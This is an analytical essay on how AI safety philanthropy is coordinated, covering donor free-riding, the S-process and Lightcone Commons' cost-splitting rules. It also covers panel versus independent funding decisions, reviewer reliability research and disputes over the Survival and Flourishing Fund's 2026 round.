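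Suppose one donor has $10 million and another has $5 million. Each wants to maximize x × G, where x is the amount it keeps for its own projects and G is the total both donors give to shared projects, in millions of dollars. Each donor therefore gives to the shared projects until its x has fallen to the level of G. The larger donor gives $5 million, which leaves it with x = 5 and G = 5. The smaller donor gives nothing, because its x is already 5, the same as G.

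Both donors would do better if the larger one gave 6.25 and the smaller one 1.25, which would raise x × G from 25 to about 28 for each of them. If they instead split the same total in proportion to their budgets, the smaller donor would pay 2.5 and its x × G would fall to 2.5 × 7.5, or about 19. The smaller donor therefore does better in this example by refusing a proportional split, even though such a split looks fair.

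Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also showed that moving money between donors who both give leaves the total given unchanged, as long as nobody loses more than they were giving. If the budgets were $9 million and $6 million, the donors would give $4 million and $1 million, again $5 million in total. New money raises the total, but by less than the amount added. If an outsider put $1 million into the shared projects under the original budgets, the larger donor would cut its gift from $5 million to $4.5 million, and the total would rise by only $500,000. The other $500,000 would go to the larger donor's other projects, which might not be in AI safety.

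The model leaves out the satisfaction and status that people get from giving, which can lead them to give more when others do. AP's *TED's Audacious Project raised $1B from donors in 2 days* (2026) describes a meeting in California where 35 wealthy families committed $1.03 billion to more than a dozen nonprofits. Staff had spent over a year choosing the groups and sharpening their plans. Each family had to be willing to commit at least $10 million, and the families decided how much to give each group only at the meeting. According to AP, many give more than the minimum, partly because of what others commit there. In the model, one donor's gift makes the next donor give less. Here it seems to have had the opposite effect, though it is hard to be sure because nobody knows what the families would have given separately.

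### GiveWell's attempt at a fair share

GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, faced this problem when Good Ventures began funding the same charities as the public. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky called it the "giver's dilemma" in a 2014 post. If two donors are each prepared to fill a charity's whole funding gap, whichever of them learns the other's plans has a reason to give nothing, so both have a reason to be secretive or misleading about their plans.

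Good Ventures had far more money than most of GiveWell's other donors. If it filled whatever gap remained at year's end, a small donor's gift would only save Good Ventures money. If it matched what others gave, excellent charities would be underfunded whenever other donors were slow to give. In 2015 GiveWell instead recommended that Good Ventures pay a set share, roughly half, of the most valuable funding gaps and leave the rest to others.

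A set share works only if other donors believe the funder will stick to it. Good Ventures could afford the other half too, so a donor might reasonably guess that it would pay that half before a good charity had to cut its programmes.

Good Ventures now commits fixed sums years ahead. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reported that Good Ventures and Coefficient had committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028. If they keep to those sums, another donor's gift adds to the total instead of replacing their money. Reid also argued for spending before other donors do, because Coefficient expects much more money from them in the coming years and spending now can create larger projects for them to fund.

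Smaller funds have agreed to split costs case by case. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Meta Fund shared the cost of a two-year research post at Harvard. The researcher planned to study the psychology of both effective altruism and longtermism, and the Long Term Future Fund's April 2019 grant decisions explained that each fund's remit fitted one half of the work. Such deals are easy between two funds that talk to each other, but ten donors with 200 applicants would have to negotiate hundreds of them.

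### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method called the S-process, which replaces those negotiations with a calculation. The S stands for simulation, according to Oliver Habryka, who helped build the software. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. He explained the method in an interview with Austin Chen, who has applied to SFF on behalf of Manifund.

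For each applicant they assess, reviewers draw a curve, called a marginal value function, that shows how much they value each additional dollar. The curve normally slopes downwards, since the first $100,000 might keep a team together and the fifth $100,000 might pay for a better office. The reviewers then meet to compare their assessments. They choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can back as many topics as they like, and they can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

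Donors also draw curves, which show how much of their money they want each reviewer to direct. A donor might want one reviewer to direct the first million dollars and a second reviewer to direct the next million. Donors can also defer to a synthetic reviewer that averages everyone's opinions. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the grants based on this average in a separate column, beside the recommendations of three panels.

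The software then spends the money in turns. At each turn, it takes a small amount from one reviewer's budget and gives it to the applicant that reviewer values most, given what each applicant has already received. The table shows a simplified case with two invented reviewers, Ana and Ben, who each have $300,000 and spend it in steps of $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's value for the first, second and third $100,000 | Ben's value for the same |
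|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 2 | 10, 5, 2 |
| B | 7, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| C | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 6, 3 |

Ben goes first and funds A, his favourite. Ana also likes A best, but A already has its first $100,000 and she values the second $100,000 at only 6, so she funds B, which she values at 7. Ben then funds C, Ana funds A, Ben funds C again and Ana funds B again. Each applicant ends up with $200,000.

Suppose Ben pretends to see no value in A. He spends all three turns on C, while Ana pays for A twice and for B once. A still gets $200,000, but C gets $300,000 and B only $100,000. Ben gains 2 points by his true values, and Ana loses 4 by hers. The pretence works because they both value A, so Ana pays for it when Ben doesn't.

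The main safeguard is that donors decide how much money to put behind each reviewer only after seeing the reviewers' arguments and the grants that would result. Habryka told Chen that donors should then check whether anyone has ranked a group low in the hope that others would pay for it. A donor unhappy with the reasoning can cut a planned $2 million to $200,000, or withdraw.

That freedom could leave applicants with less than they had hoped for, but recent SFF rounds have exceeded their estimates. The fund distributed $19.86 million in 2024, after an estimate of $5 million to $15 million. It recommended $34.33 million in 2025, after an estimate of $10 million to $20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. These rounds provide little evidence about free riding between donors, because Jaan Tallinn has been SFF's main source of money and so has had few other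 donors to rely on.

### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, applies the S-process to many donors at once. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) summarizes the method in two rules. Donors fund what they value most, and when several want to fund the same thing, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.

Every donor and reviewer enters a funding order, the order in which they would ideally hand out money. A donor might fund project Alpha until another dollar there is worth no more than a dollar for project Beta, then fund both until another dollar for either is worth no more than a dollar for Gamma, and so on until the money runs out. Donors can also put reviewers in their funding order to delegate some or all of their giving.

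Donors who want to give a project different amounts split only the amount they agree on. Suppose two donors have equal budgets, and the first wants to fund a project up to $100,000 and the second up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 equally and the second donor pays the other $50,000, so the first pays $50,000 in total and the second $100,000. When someone joins, leaves or changes a budget, the software can recalculate everyone's share at once.

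Donors can read all the applications and almost all the reviews, and simulate where their money would go, before they decide whether to take part. Habryka estimates that a donor who brings a trusted reviewer can reach a decision in two or three hours. He recommends about 10 hours for donors who have to choose a reviewer and about 50 for those who want to pick projects themselves.

At the end of the round, all the donors lock in their amounts. If one changes something, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved the result. Donors then have two months to pay. The platform bars anyone who doesn't pay from all future rounds, rather than suing them, and looks for a replacement donor.

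Reviewers receive 2 percentage points of the 5% fee, and only on money that donors give on their advice. Habryka named seven reviewers for the first round. If donors had given $20 million on their advice, split equally among the seven, each reviewer would have earned about $57,000. The fee rewards reviewers for earning donors' trust, but a reviewer who persuades a donor to save the money for a better year earns nothing.

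The platform also addresses the problem that nobody wants to pay first. Donors can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into that person's budget. The donors in the round then share the cost as if they had all paid at the start. The early funder risks losing the money only if the round rejects the project, and donors can refund part of the grant if the project narrowly missed being funded.

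Lightcone Commons had decided its first-round grants by November 2026. In July, Habryka had expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million. Manifund puts the total at $45 million, nearly twice the top of that range, so donors were evidently willing to join on these terms. The total cannot show whether any of them understated their interest in a project, since only they know what they would have paid alone.

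### What a donor gains by hiding its interest

Suppose two donors bring $10 million and $5 million to a round, and both want the same $3 million project. The larger donor supplies two-thirds of the money in the round, so it pays $2 million and the smaller donor pays $1 million. At the full rate, fees add $100,000 for the larger donor and $50,000 for the smaller one. The smaller donor could lower its share in several ways, as long as the larger donor still wants the project enough to cover the rest.

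| What the smaller donor does | Larger donor pays | Smaller donor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its full interest | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Brings only $2 million to the platform and gives $3 million elsewhere | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Claims to want only the first $1.5 million of the project | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Hides its interest completely | $3.0 million | Nothing |

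The project gets $3 million in every case. If the smaller donor hides its interest, it has an extra $1 million for causes that the larger donor may not care about, and the larger donor has $1 million less for its lowest-priority projects. The applicants who miss out on grants as a result have no connection with the shared project and won't know why they were turned down.

Hiding is risky because the larger donor might do the same. If both leave the project out, it gets nothing unless one of them gives in and pays the whole $3 million. The simulation reduces this risk because the smaller donor can remove the project from its funding order, check whether the larger one still covers it, and put it back if not.

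The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has taken part in four SFF rounds and reviewed for the first round of Lightcone Commons, expects honesty to usually prevail. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he says people can game the system a little, but only in obvious ways, which defeats the purpose. He credits SFF with getting everyone to agree not to game the system and with excluding those who try, and he wants Lightcone Commons to do the same.

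Several features of the platform discourage cheating. All donors and reviewers can see each reviewer's funding order by default, and donors can read most of the written reasoning. A reviewer who praises a group in private and ranks it last has to explain the ranking to people who may have heard the praise. Rounds take place every three months, so someone who gains $1 million by cheating in October may have to deal with the same donors in January.

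These deterrents work better on reviewers than on donors. Reviewers need a good reputation to direct money, but donors bring their own and don't have to justify their taste. A donor who ranks a popular project low may simply disagree with everyone else. A donor can also do what the second row of the table shows without lying, because the platform counts only the money a donor brings to the round and lets anyone give elsewhere. Doing so saves the donor $150,000 in fees on the other $3 million.

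The website describes the proportional rule as imperfect but "good enough". That seems right for donors who already want to cooperate and mainly need a quick way to divide the cost. In the standard model, though, the smaller donor can still do best by letting the larger one pay, and it holds back mostly to protect its reputation.

### Pledges that depend on other donors

Some worthwhile projects would go unfunded even if everyone were completely honest, because Lightcone Commons asks reviewers to rank projects as if they were advising the only donor in the round. Suppose each of the two donors would get as much value from the $3 million project as from $2.1 million spent on its own favourites. Neither would pay the full $3 million, so the project stays low in both funding orders and the software never reaches it. If they split the cost, the larger donor would pay $2 million and the smaller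 one $1 million, both less than the $2.1 million at which each values the project.

A conditional pledge can save such a project. If the larger donor offers $2 million on condition that the smaller one gives $1 million, the smaller donor can no longer count on getting the project for free. The pledge must be credible, because a smaller donor that suspects the larger one would pay anyway has little reason to accept.

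Tallinn made a pledge of this kind to the platform as a whole. He offered $10 million for the first round if other donors brought $10 million. The tentative list at the launch had about $14.3 million from others:

| Donor | Tentative amount |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| First anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, which closed the next month | About $2 million |
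| ARM Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

On these figures, Moskovitz was the only donor whose withdrawal alone would have broken the condition on Tallinn's money. Without his $5 million, the others would have had $9.3 million, and the round would have lost $15 million. The first anonymous donor could have left without affecting Tallinn's money. A threshold puts strong pressure on any donor who can determine whether the total reaches it, and very little on everyone else. Moskovitz's own plan to give $10 million over the first year depended on the first round going well.

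Tallinn's condition was probably believable, because he could have given the money through SFF instead. For the same reason, AI safety projects as a whole would have lost much less than $10 million if the condition had not been met.

A matching pledge spreads the incentive more evenly between small and large donors, because every outside dollar releases some money until the pledge runs out. Donors in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have promised to match outside gifts to particular groups at rates such as 0.5x, 1x or 3x, up to a limit. To collect a $300,000 pledge in full, a group would need $600,000 from outside at 0.5x but only $100,000 at 3x. SFF hoped the pledges would encourage other donors and make the groups less dependent on any one source.

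In 2025 the S-process software also gave a higher score to applicants who accepted part of their grant as a matching pledge, because SFF's money would bring in outside money. At a 1x match, each SFF dollar comes with one outside dollar. But the outside dollar is a gain only if the donor would otherwise have spent it on something less useful. If the donor had planned to give to the group anyway, the pledge raises the group's score without bringing in any extra money.

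Habryka dropped the automatic boost from Lightcone Commons. Its reviewers may treat a matching offer as evidence like any other when they judge how much good a grant would do. One commenter on his post had been through an SFF round with a matching pledge and approved of the change, reasoning that much matching money would have arrived anyway. The commenter also noted that Moskovitz's money could end up on both sides of a match if a Coefficient grant counted as the outside gift that released his money on Lightcone Commons. Habryka replied that he didn't expect many applicants to ask for matching grants, and that if they did, the platform could make sure to pay only in matching amounts.

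### One shared platform or several

Cost sharing works best when all the likely donors use the same platform. If the $5 million donor uses Lightcone Commons and the $10 million donor does not, the software cannot split costs between them. Each new donor also gives the others someone else to share costs with, which pulls the field towards a single platform.

Zvi argues for a funding platform with new donors in mind, especially employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who can sell shares once the companies go public. He expects most of them to be busy and to know little about the field. He thinks that without help they will fund safe, familiar groups, give to cautious regranting organisations that all make the same mistakes, or put off giving for years. A platform gives them reviewers, applications and payment services without their having to build a foundation. Zvi is a paid reviewer for the platform,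 although his argument doesn't depend on that.

A platform that most donors use risks becoming a gatekeeper, even if it never decides on a grant. Habryka has made a similar complaint about SFF. He told Chen that its managers' strong opinions about acceptable grants shaped a process meant to leave the choice to donors and reviewers. He said their treatment of advocacy groups in the disputed 2026 round finally pushed him to build an alternative.

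Habryka responds to the worry about his own platform, Lightcone Commons, by saying that it has very few rules to abuse. Nobody can veto another donor's grant. Donors keep their money until the end, can bring their own reviewers and can leave at any time. Reviewers can recommend groups that never applied. Habryka also plans to publish the code within a few months of the start, so that anyone who dislikes how he runs the platform can copy it and run their own.

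Lightcone's staff still have some influence over where money goes. They read every application and give it one to five stars before the reviewers see it. Reviewers don't have to read every application, so a low rating could mean that nobody else looks at a proposal. One commenter asked whether staff would judge the merits of projects or only check that forms were complete and clear. Habryka also chooses the reviewers, except those donors bring, and serves as one himself. He can remove a donor from a round if the final negotiations make no progress, though he thinks this is very unlikely.

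Practical rules can also exclude people. According to the launch post, the platform would probably be unable to pay anyone in India or Russia. An Indian researcher replied that India's law on foreign contributions restricts charitable grants but not payment for services, and asked whether the platform could hire people under contract instead. Habryka said he would look into it and might widen the rules. If there were several large platforms, the researcher could have tried another, but with only one, access for everyone in India would depend on how soon its staff resolved the legal question.

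Publishing the code would offer limited protection, because a rival could easily copy the software but would still need donors, reviewers and a large set of applications, and most of those would be on the original platform. The freedom to leave is a stronger protection. The largest donors on the launch list already had other ways to give, Tallinn through SFF and Moskovitz through Coefficient. Leaving would be harder for new donors without staff of their own and for applicants whose other funders had moved to the platform.

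Other funders can also run their own programmes on the same system. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, the Epistemics Fund, a separate fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, was taking applications through the platform by November, and each application also entered the standard round. Applicants therefore get a second chance at funding from one form. The fund now relies on Lightcone's software to receive its applications.

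## One selection panel or many independent funders

If one platform handled most applications for AI safety funding, researchers could still have many chances of success, as long as many people on it could each approve a grant alone. If those people had to agree as a panel, each project would have only one chance. The better arrangement depends partly on which mistakes donors most want to avoid.

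A funder can reject a sound project or fund a harmful one. In AI safety, a harmful project might publish a technique that helps people build dangerous systems, or run a campaign so reckless that it discredits the rest of the field. Many other grants achieve nothing, but the only loss is the money.

### What happens when more people can say yes

Suppose each of five funders accepts a sound project with probability 0.3 and a harmful one with probability 0.05, and they judge independently. All five reject a sound project with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so at least one accepts it with probability 83%. At least one accepts a harmful project with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

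If the same five people instead sit on a panel that funds a project only when a majority votes for it, the panel funds 16% of sound projects and 0.1% of harmful ones. The table shows the results for every possible voting rule.

| Votes needed out of five | Sound projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any funder can act alone) | 83% | 23% |
| 2 | 47% | 2.3% |
| 3 (a majority) | 16% | 0.1% |
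| 4 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 5 (anyone can block) | 0.2% | Almost none |

A single funder would accept 30% and 5%, so requiring two votes out of five does better on both counts.

The best rule depends on how much damage a harmful project does. If 5% of applications are harmful, letting anyone fund a project alone is best as long as the damage from a harmful project is less than about 34 times the benefit of a sound one. Requiring two votes is better between 34 and about 270 times, and requiring a majority is worthwhile only above that. These thresholds don't include the cost of the grants, but they suggest that a majority rule makes sense mainly for work that could go catastrophically wrong.

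The comparison unfairly favors independent funders, because accepting 83% of sound projects takes about five times as much money as accepting 16%. A panel with that much money could accept projects with lower scores. Suppose each member's score is the project's true merit plus some random error, and the panel averages the five scores, which cancels much of the error. If errors follow a bell curve, a panel that accepted 83% of sound projects would accept only 6% of harmful ones, compared with 23% for five separate funders. So pooling opinions works better if the members' errors are independent and the panel is willing to accept lower scores. Separate funders are most useful when one of those conditions fails.

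### When funders think alike

Funders often read the same posts, ask the same advisers and hire from each other. To see how much this matters, suppose that with probability c a single verdict applies to all five, and that otherwise each funder judges independently. Then c is also the correlation between any two funders' decisions on projects of the same kind.

| Correlation | At least one of five accepts: sound / harmful | Majority of five accepts: sound / harmful |
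|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% / 23% | 16% / 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 57% / 14% | 23% / 2.6% |
| 1 | 30% / 5% | 30% / 5% |

With a correlation of 0.5, five separate funders find only about as many sound projects as 2.3 independent ones would. The panel loses most of its protection against harmful projects, letting through 22 times as many as a panel of independent members would. When the correlation reaches 1, the choice between a panel and separate funders makes no difference, because everyone has the same opinion.

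AI safety has few people who could give independent opinions. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. They also move between funders, as Manifund's bulletin shows. The leader of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Several managers of the Long-Term Future Fund plan to keep making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, and Caleb Parikh, an adviser to the Transformative AI Fund, also reviews for Lightcone.

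People who move in the same circles can still disagree, and nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety funders reach the same verdict on the same proposal. Lightcone Commons would be a good place to measure this, since it imports applications that other funders have already judged. Agreement is a problem only when funders share the same mistake, since two funders who have both read a convincing test result should agree about it.

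There is little evidence on how many sound projects AI safety funders miss. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving, but that it had been "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects it found when it looked for missed opportunities. This is some reason to think that wrongful rejections are rarer than the example above assumes. But a funder that searches with its own standards will probably overlook projects those standards lead it to undervalue. It also cannot find projects that people never proposed because they expected rejection.

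### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each relies on their own judgment, the group will take the step more often than it should.

Suppose a project would do one unit of harm, and each funder's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each funder has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good project. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58% with five funders and 82% with ten. The funder who acts is the one who made the largest error in the project's favour, even though nobody is biased or selfish.

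The paper's remedy is a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. They could talk first and pool their evidence, accept the group's decision, or each adjust their own estimate to account for the others having held back.

That last correction is modest. In the first example, with five funders and again assuming that 5% of applications are harmful, a funder who likes a project and knows nothing about the others' opinions should think it has a 0.9% chance of being harmful. If the other four have all turned it down, the chance rises to 2.9%, which is more than three times as high but still lower than for the average application. Funders reject most sound projects too, so other funders learn little from a rejection unless it comes with a reason.

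In practice, grant reviewers often don't learn the reason. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) reviewers in 2026, complains that reviewers lacked information that professional grantmakers have about various organisations. The reviewer also suspects that SFF is poorly set up to handle adverse selection, in which a funder receives many applications that better-informed funders have already rejected.

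A stricter remedy is to give each funder a veto, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that a similar problem arises when any one person can block a step. The funder who most underestimates a project then decides whether it goes ahead. Unusual projects suffer most because more funders are likely to misjudge them.

Giving several funders a veto can stop nearly all harmful projects, but it can also stop most sound projects that seem strange. Suppose a project has found a backer and four other funders can each veto it. If each has a 50% chance of vetoing a harmful project, only 6% of such projects survive. If each has a 10% chance of vetoing an ordinary sound project, 66% survive. But if a sound project is strange enough to raise that chance to 30%, only 24% survive.

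Vetoes are therefore easier to defend if they apply only to harm that would be hard to undo, such as the publication of a dangerous technique. If a grant pays for a misguided research programme, other funders can criticise the work and decline to renew it.

### How reliable reviewers are

Most experiments on how well reviewers judge proposals come from biomedical research. In *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They collected ratings and written critiques from 43 reviewers on 25 cancer research proposals. On average, two ratings of the same proposal were no more alike than two ratings of different proposals, so a proposal's score appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

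But the 25 proposals were unusually strong, and NIH had already funded most of them. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) argues that reviewers can seem not to agree at all when they are tested only on good proposals, even if they would agree across the full range of quality. Reviewers may therefore be able to reject poor proposals but still be close to guessing when they choose among the best, as a competitive fund must in its final decisions.

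In *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recorded four panels discussing proposals. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with each other, but different panels agreed less. A panel can therefore leave its meeting more confident in a ranking that another panel wouldn't have reached, and if the field has only one panel, nobody sees the other ranking.

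The evidence closest to AI safety comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2021 its organisers sent about 10% of submitted papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of these papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 38%, so the reviewers did better than chance. Still, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review. Proposals are probably harder to judge than finished papers because the results don't exist yet.

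A bias against new ideas would be worse than random error, which gives every project a similar chance of bad luck, because the same projects would lose each time. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for this bias at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, and measured novelty by whether a proposal combined medical topics that earlier papers had not. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, so a fund that recruits the best specialists could be especially hard on work in their specialities.

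Sharing scores among reviewers can add to this caution. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Reviewers scored a proposal, saw scores that they believed came from other reviewers, and could then revise their own. They lowered their scores after seeing harsher ones by more than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. If criticism also influences funders more than praise when they follow the advice to talk first to avoid the unilateralist's curse, their talks will stop some sound projects along with the harmful ones.

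Other research has found a bias towards novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, studied more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. The journals were 6.5 percentage points more likely to accept papers in the most novel fifth than in the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novelty even when reviewers' recommendations were the same. Editors may be bolder than funders because they can see whether the new idea worked. They may also be bolder because they can overrule reviewers, which isn't possible on a panel that averages scores.

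### Keeping many judges inside one pool

Donors can pool their money without requiring the people who spend it to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants programme is the largest example in AI safety that takes open applications. According to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the programme began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers, who had about $4 million between them. It has since grown to about 40 people with a combined $20 million, and they approved over $8 million in April and May 2026.

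Speculation grantors also control access to the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it guarantees consideration there only to applicants who receive a Speculation Grant. In past rounds, more than 95% of the applications that reviewers assessed had one. A main-round reviewer can choose to consider an application without one, but rarely does. Most projects therefore need support from one of 40 grantors to enter the main round, where a smaller group with more money assesses them.

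This is an easy test to pass. If all 40 read every application and each independently had a 5% chance of approving a harmful one, at least one of them would approve 87% of harmful projects. The real figure must be lower because few of them can read everything, but the programme still relies heavily on the later review to catch mistakes.

To make the 40 careful, SFF later raises or cuts each person's budget depending on how the main round values their grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* calls this method "impact futures". Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme that also drew on Tallinn's money, relied on some of the same people. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, they could use their Speculation Grant budgets to fund urgent applications at once, and the programme then adjusted those budgets according to how much value it thought the grants had produced.

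The adjustment gives people a reason to avoid reckless grants, but also to guess what the main round's reviewers will like. Someone who backs an excellent project loses money if the reviewers don't understand it. Over several rounds, budgets should shift towards people whose taste matches the reviewers', making the 40 opinions less independent than they look. SFF could avoid this by judging grants on their results a few years later, though people would wait much longer to learn how they had done.

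At Manifund, regrantors can approve grants within days and don't need each other's agreement. From the start of 2026 to 1 November, it channelled $7.05 million, including gifts from ordinary donors, to about 167 projects, or roughly $42,000 each. One regrantor runs a $500,000 fund there and aims to decide within a week. Because proposals and grants are public, a regrantor can see what others think of a project before paying for it. That helps with the unilateralist's curse, but a sceptical early comment could put off the next regrantor, as it did the reviewers in Lane and colleagues' experiments.

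Other funders keep the panel but let one enthusiastic member override it. Metascientists call this a "golden ticket". *Fund Ideas, Not Pedigree, to Find Fresh Insight* (Sinkjær, 2018) describes a version that the Villum Foundation in Denmark has used in its Villum Experiment programme for unconventional research. If one in ten reviewers loves a project and the rest dislike it, a panel of five has a 41% chance of including at least one admirer, who could use a golden ticket. If the project needed two votes, its chance would be 8%.

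Whether golden tickets help depends on why reviewers disagree. If they split over a proposal because it is original, a golden ticket funds work that panels tend to miss. But Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about conventional ones. Golden tickets could then mostly reward proposals that happened to get a generous reviewer. Giving each reviewer only one ticket at least limits the number of grants made this way and makes reviewers think about where to use it.

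SFF's main round works a little like giving every reviewer a golden ticket, since each directs a share of the money and can support a project that the others dislike. SFF also has a more conventional committee. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, two to five anonymous voters approve or reject grants that SFF thinks up itself, after discussion with Tallinn and two advisers. Researchers who want Tallinn's money can face three different selection systems.

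The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants ran side by side in the second half of 2023. Lightspeed organised $9.62 million of the $21.29 million that SFF announced for that round, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. So one donor can give researchers several independent chances at funding, although all of them disappear if the donor leaves.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 Main Round

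The 2026 Main Round had twelve reviewers in three tracks. The Main Track covered everything, the Freedom Track covered ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and the Fairness Track covered ways to use AI to help disadvantaged people. SFF published an estimate for each track before applications closed in April and announced the results on 30 September. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, include small revisions that SFF made in October.

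| Part of the round | Reviewers | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Average of the reviewers' opinions | n/a | none | 10.40 |
| Total | 12 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

SFF exceeded its estimated range in eight of the eleven rounds it announced from 2019 to 2024, sometimes only slightly, and never fell below it. Most of the excess in 2026 came from a second donor, Moskovitz, who joined after the call for applications had named only Tallinn as a funder. But Tallinn's own $34.10 million also exceeded the top of the range.

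More surprisingly, the Freedom Track received nearly eight times the top of its estimate and overtook the Main Track, which was meant to be the largest. Reviewers in every track could assess every eligible application, so the half of the money that went to the Freedom Track didn't necessarily fund projects about freedom. The totals may reflect which reviewers the donors trusted more than they reflect which topics the donors preferred.

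The round had twelve reviewers but effectively relied on fewer opinions. By the concentration index, it had the equivalent of about 8.4 equally influential judges if reviewers within each track had equal influence, and fewer if they did not. The reviewers' average opinion guided only about a sixth of the money, so an applicant with one strong supporter could do well if the donors trusted that person.

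Reviewers had too little time for the number of applications. They faced about 200, up from about 120 in 2025, and SFF had told them to expect 30 hours of work. That allows nine minutes per application if none of that time goes to meetings. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that SFF asked reviewers to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. Its author read no application in full and said that other reviewers often relied on AI summaries.

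A member of SFF's team replied that reviewers only had to form opinions on 50 applications and had split the closer reading among themselves. This makes the workload more reasonable, but it also means fewer people looked closely at each project. Zvi, who reviewed in the same round, agreed with the specific criticisms and said he had again spent more than 30 hours, but he still viewed SFF positively overall. Even the critical post included a guess that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

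The most serious dispute was over a veto held by Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF. SFC can refuse to handle a grant it considers too risky, even if the reviewers recommend it. SFF had also tried to limit how much of its money went to advocacy, and the critical post called the rules confusing. In September, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some reviewers, and that SFC had not handled some of the recommended grants. SFF announced the results on September 30, within the planned month but more than five months after applications closed.

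SFC asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Its early messages told reviewers and Speculation Grant-makers that this panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the panel only ever gave advice. Ashkie took responsibility for the mistake, which SFC attributed to internal confusion about the panel's role.

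Only SFC could veto a grant, so one organisation could overrule twelve reviewers chosen for their different views. Any reviewers who thought nine organisations could block a grant had a reason to spend their limited time on safer projects, though there is no public evidence of how many did.

SFC invited groups to the panel that it had previously recommended for funding or worked with, because they know the field, so some members may be judging competitors for the same donors' money. FAR.AI, for example, sits on the panel and has received funding from SFF. Four of the nine organisations have agreed to be named. SFC usually tells reviewers how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the donors can see who gave each one. This secrecy lets members speak freely but makes it hard for a rejected applicant to spot a conflict of interest.

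A veto can also come too late to stop all of the funding. In October SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, but it had already paid that person a Speculation Grant. SFC expects to refuse more AI-related grants and consult the panel more often if AI causes more upheaval in the coming years.

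## Which institutions and people get the money

A research grant can help its recipient long after the money runs out, because later funders will see it on the recipient's CV. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. If most funders merged into one pool, a single panel's close decision could shape a researcher's career, whereas several separate panels would each judge the researcher afresh.

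### How one early grant leads to others

Cumulative advantage is hard to measure because researchers who keep winning grants may be better than their rivals. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, addressed this problem with data from the main Dutch programme for young scientists. The programme scores applicants and funds everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same score, so luck largely decides which of them get the €250,000 early-career grant.

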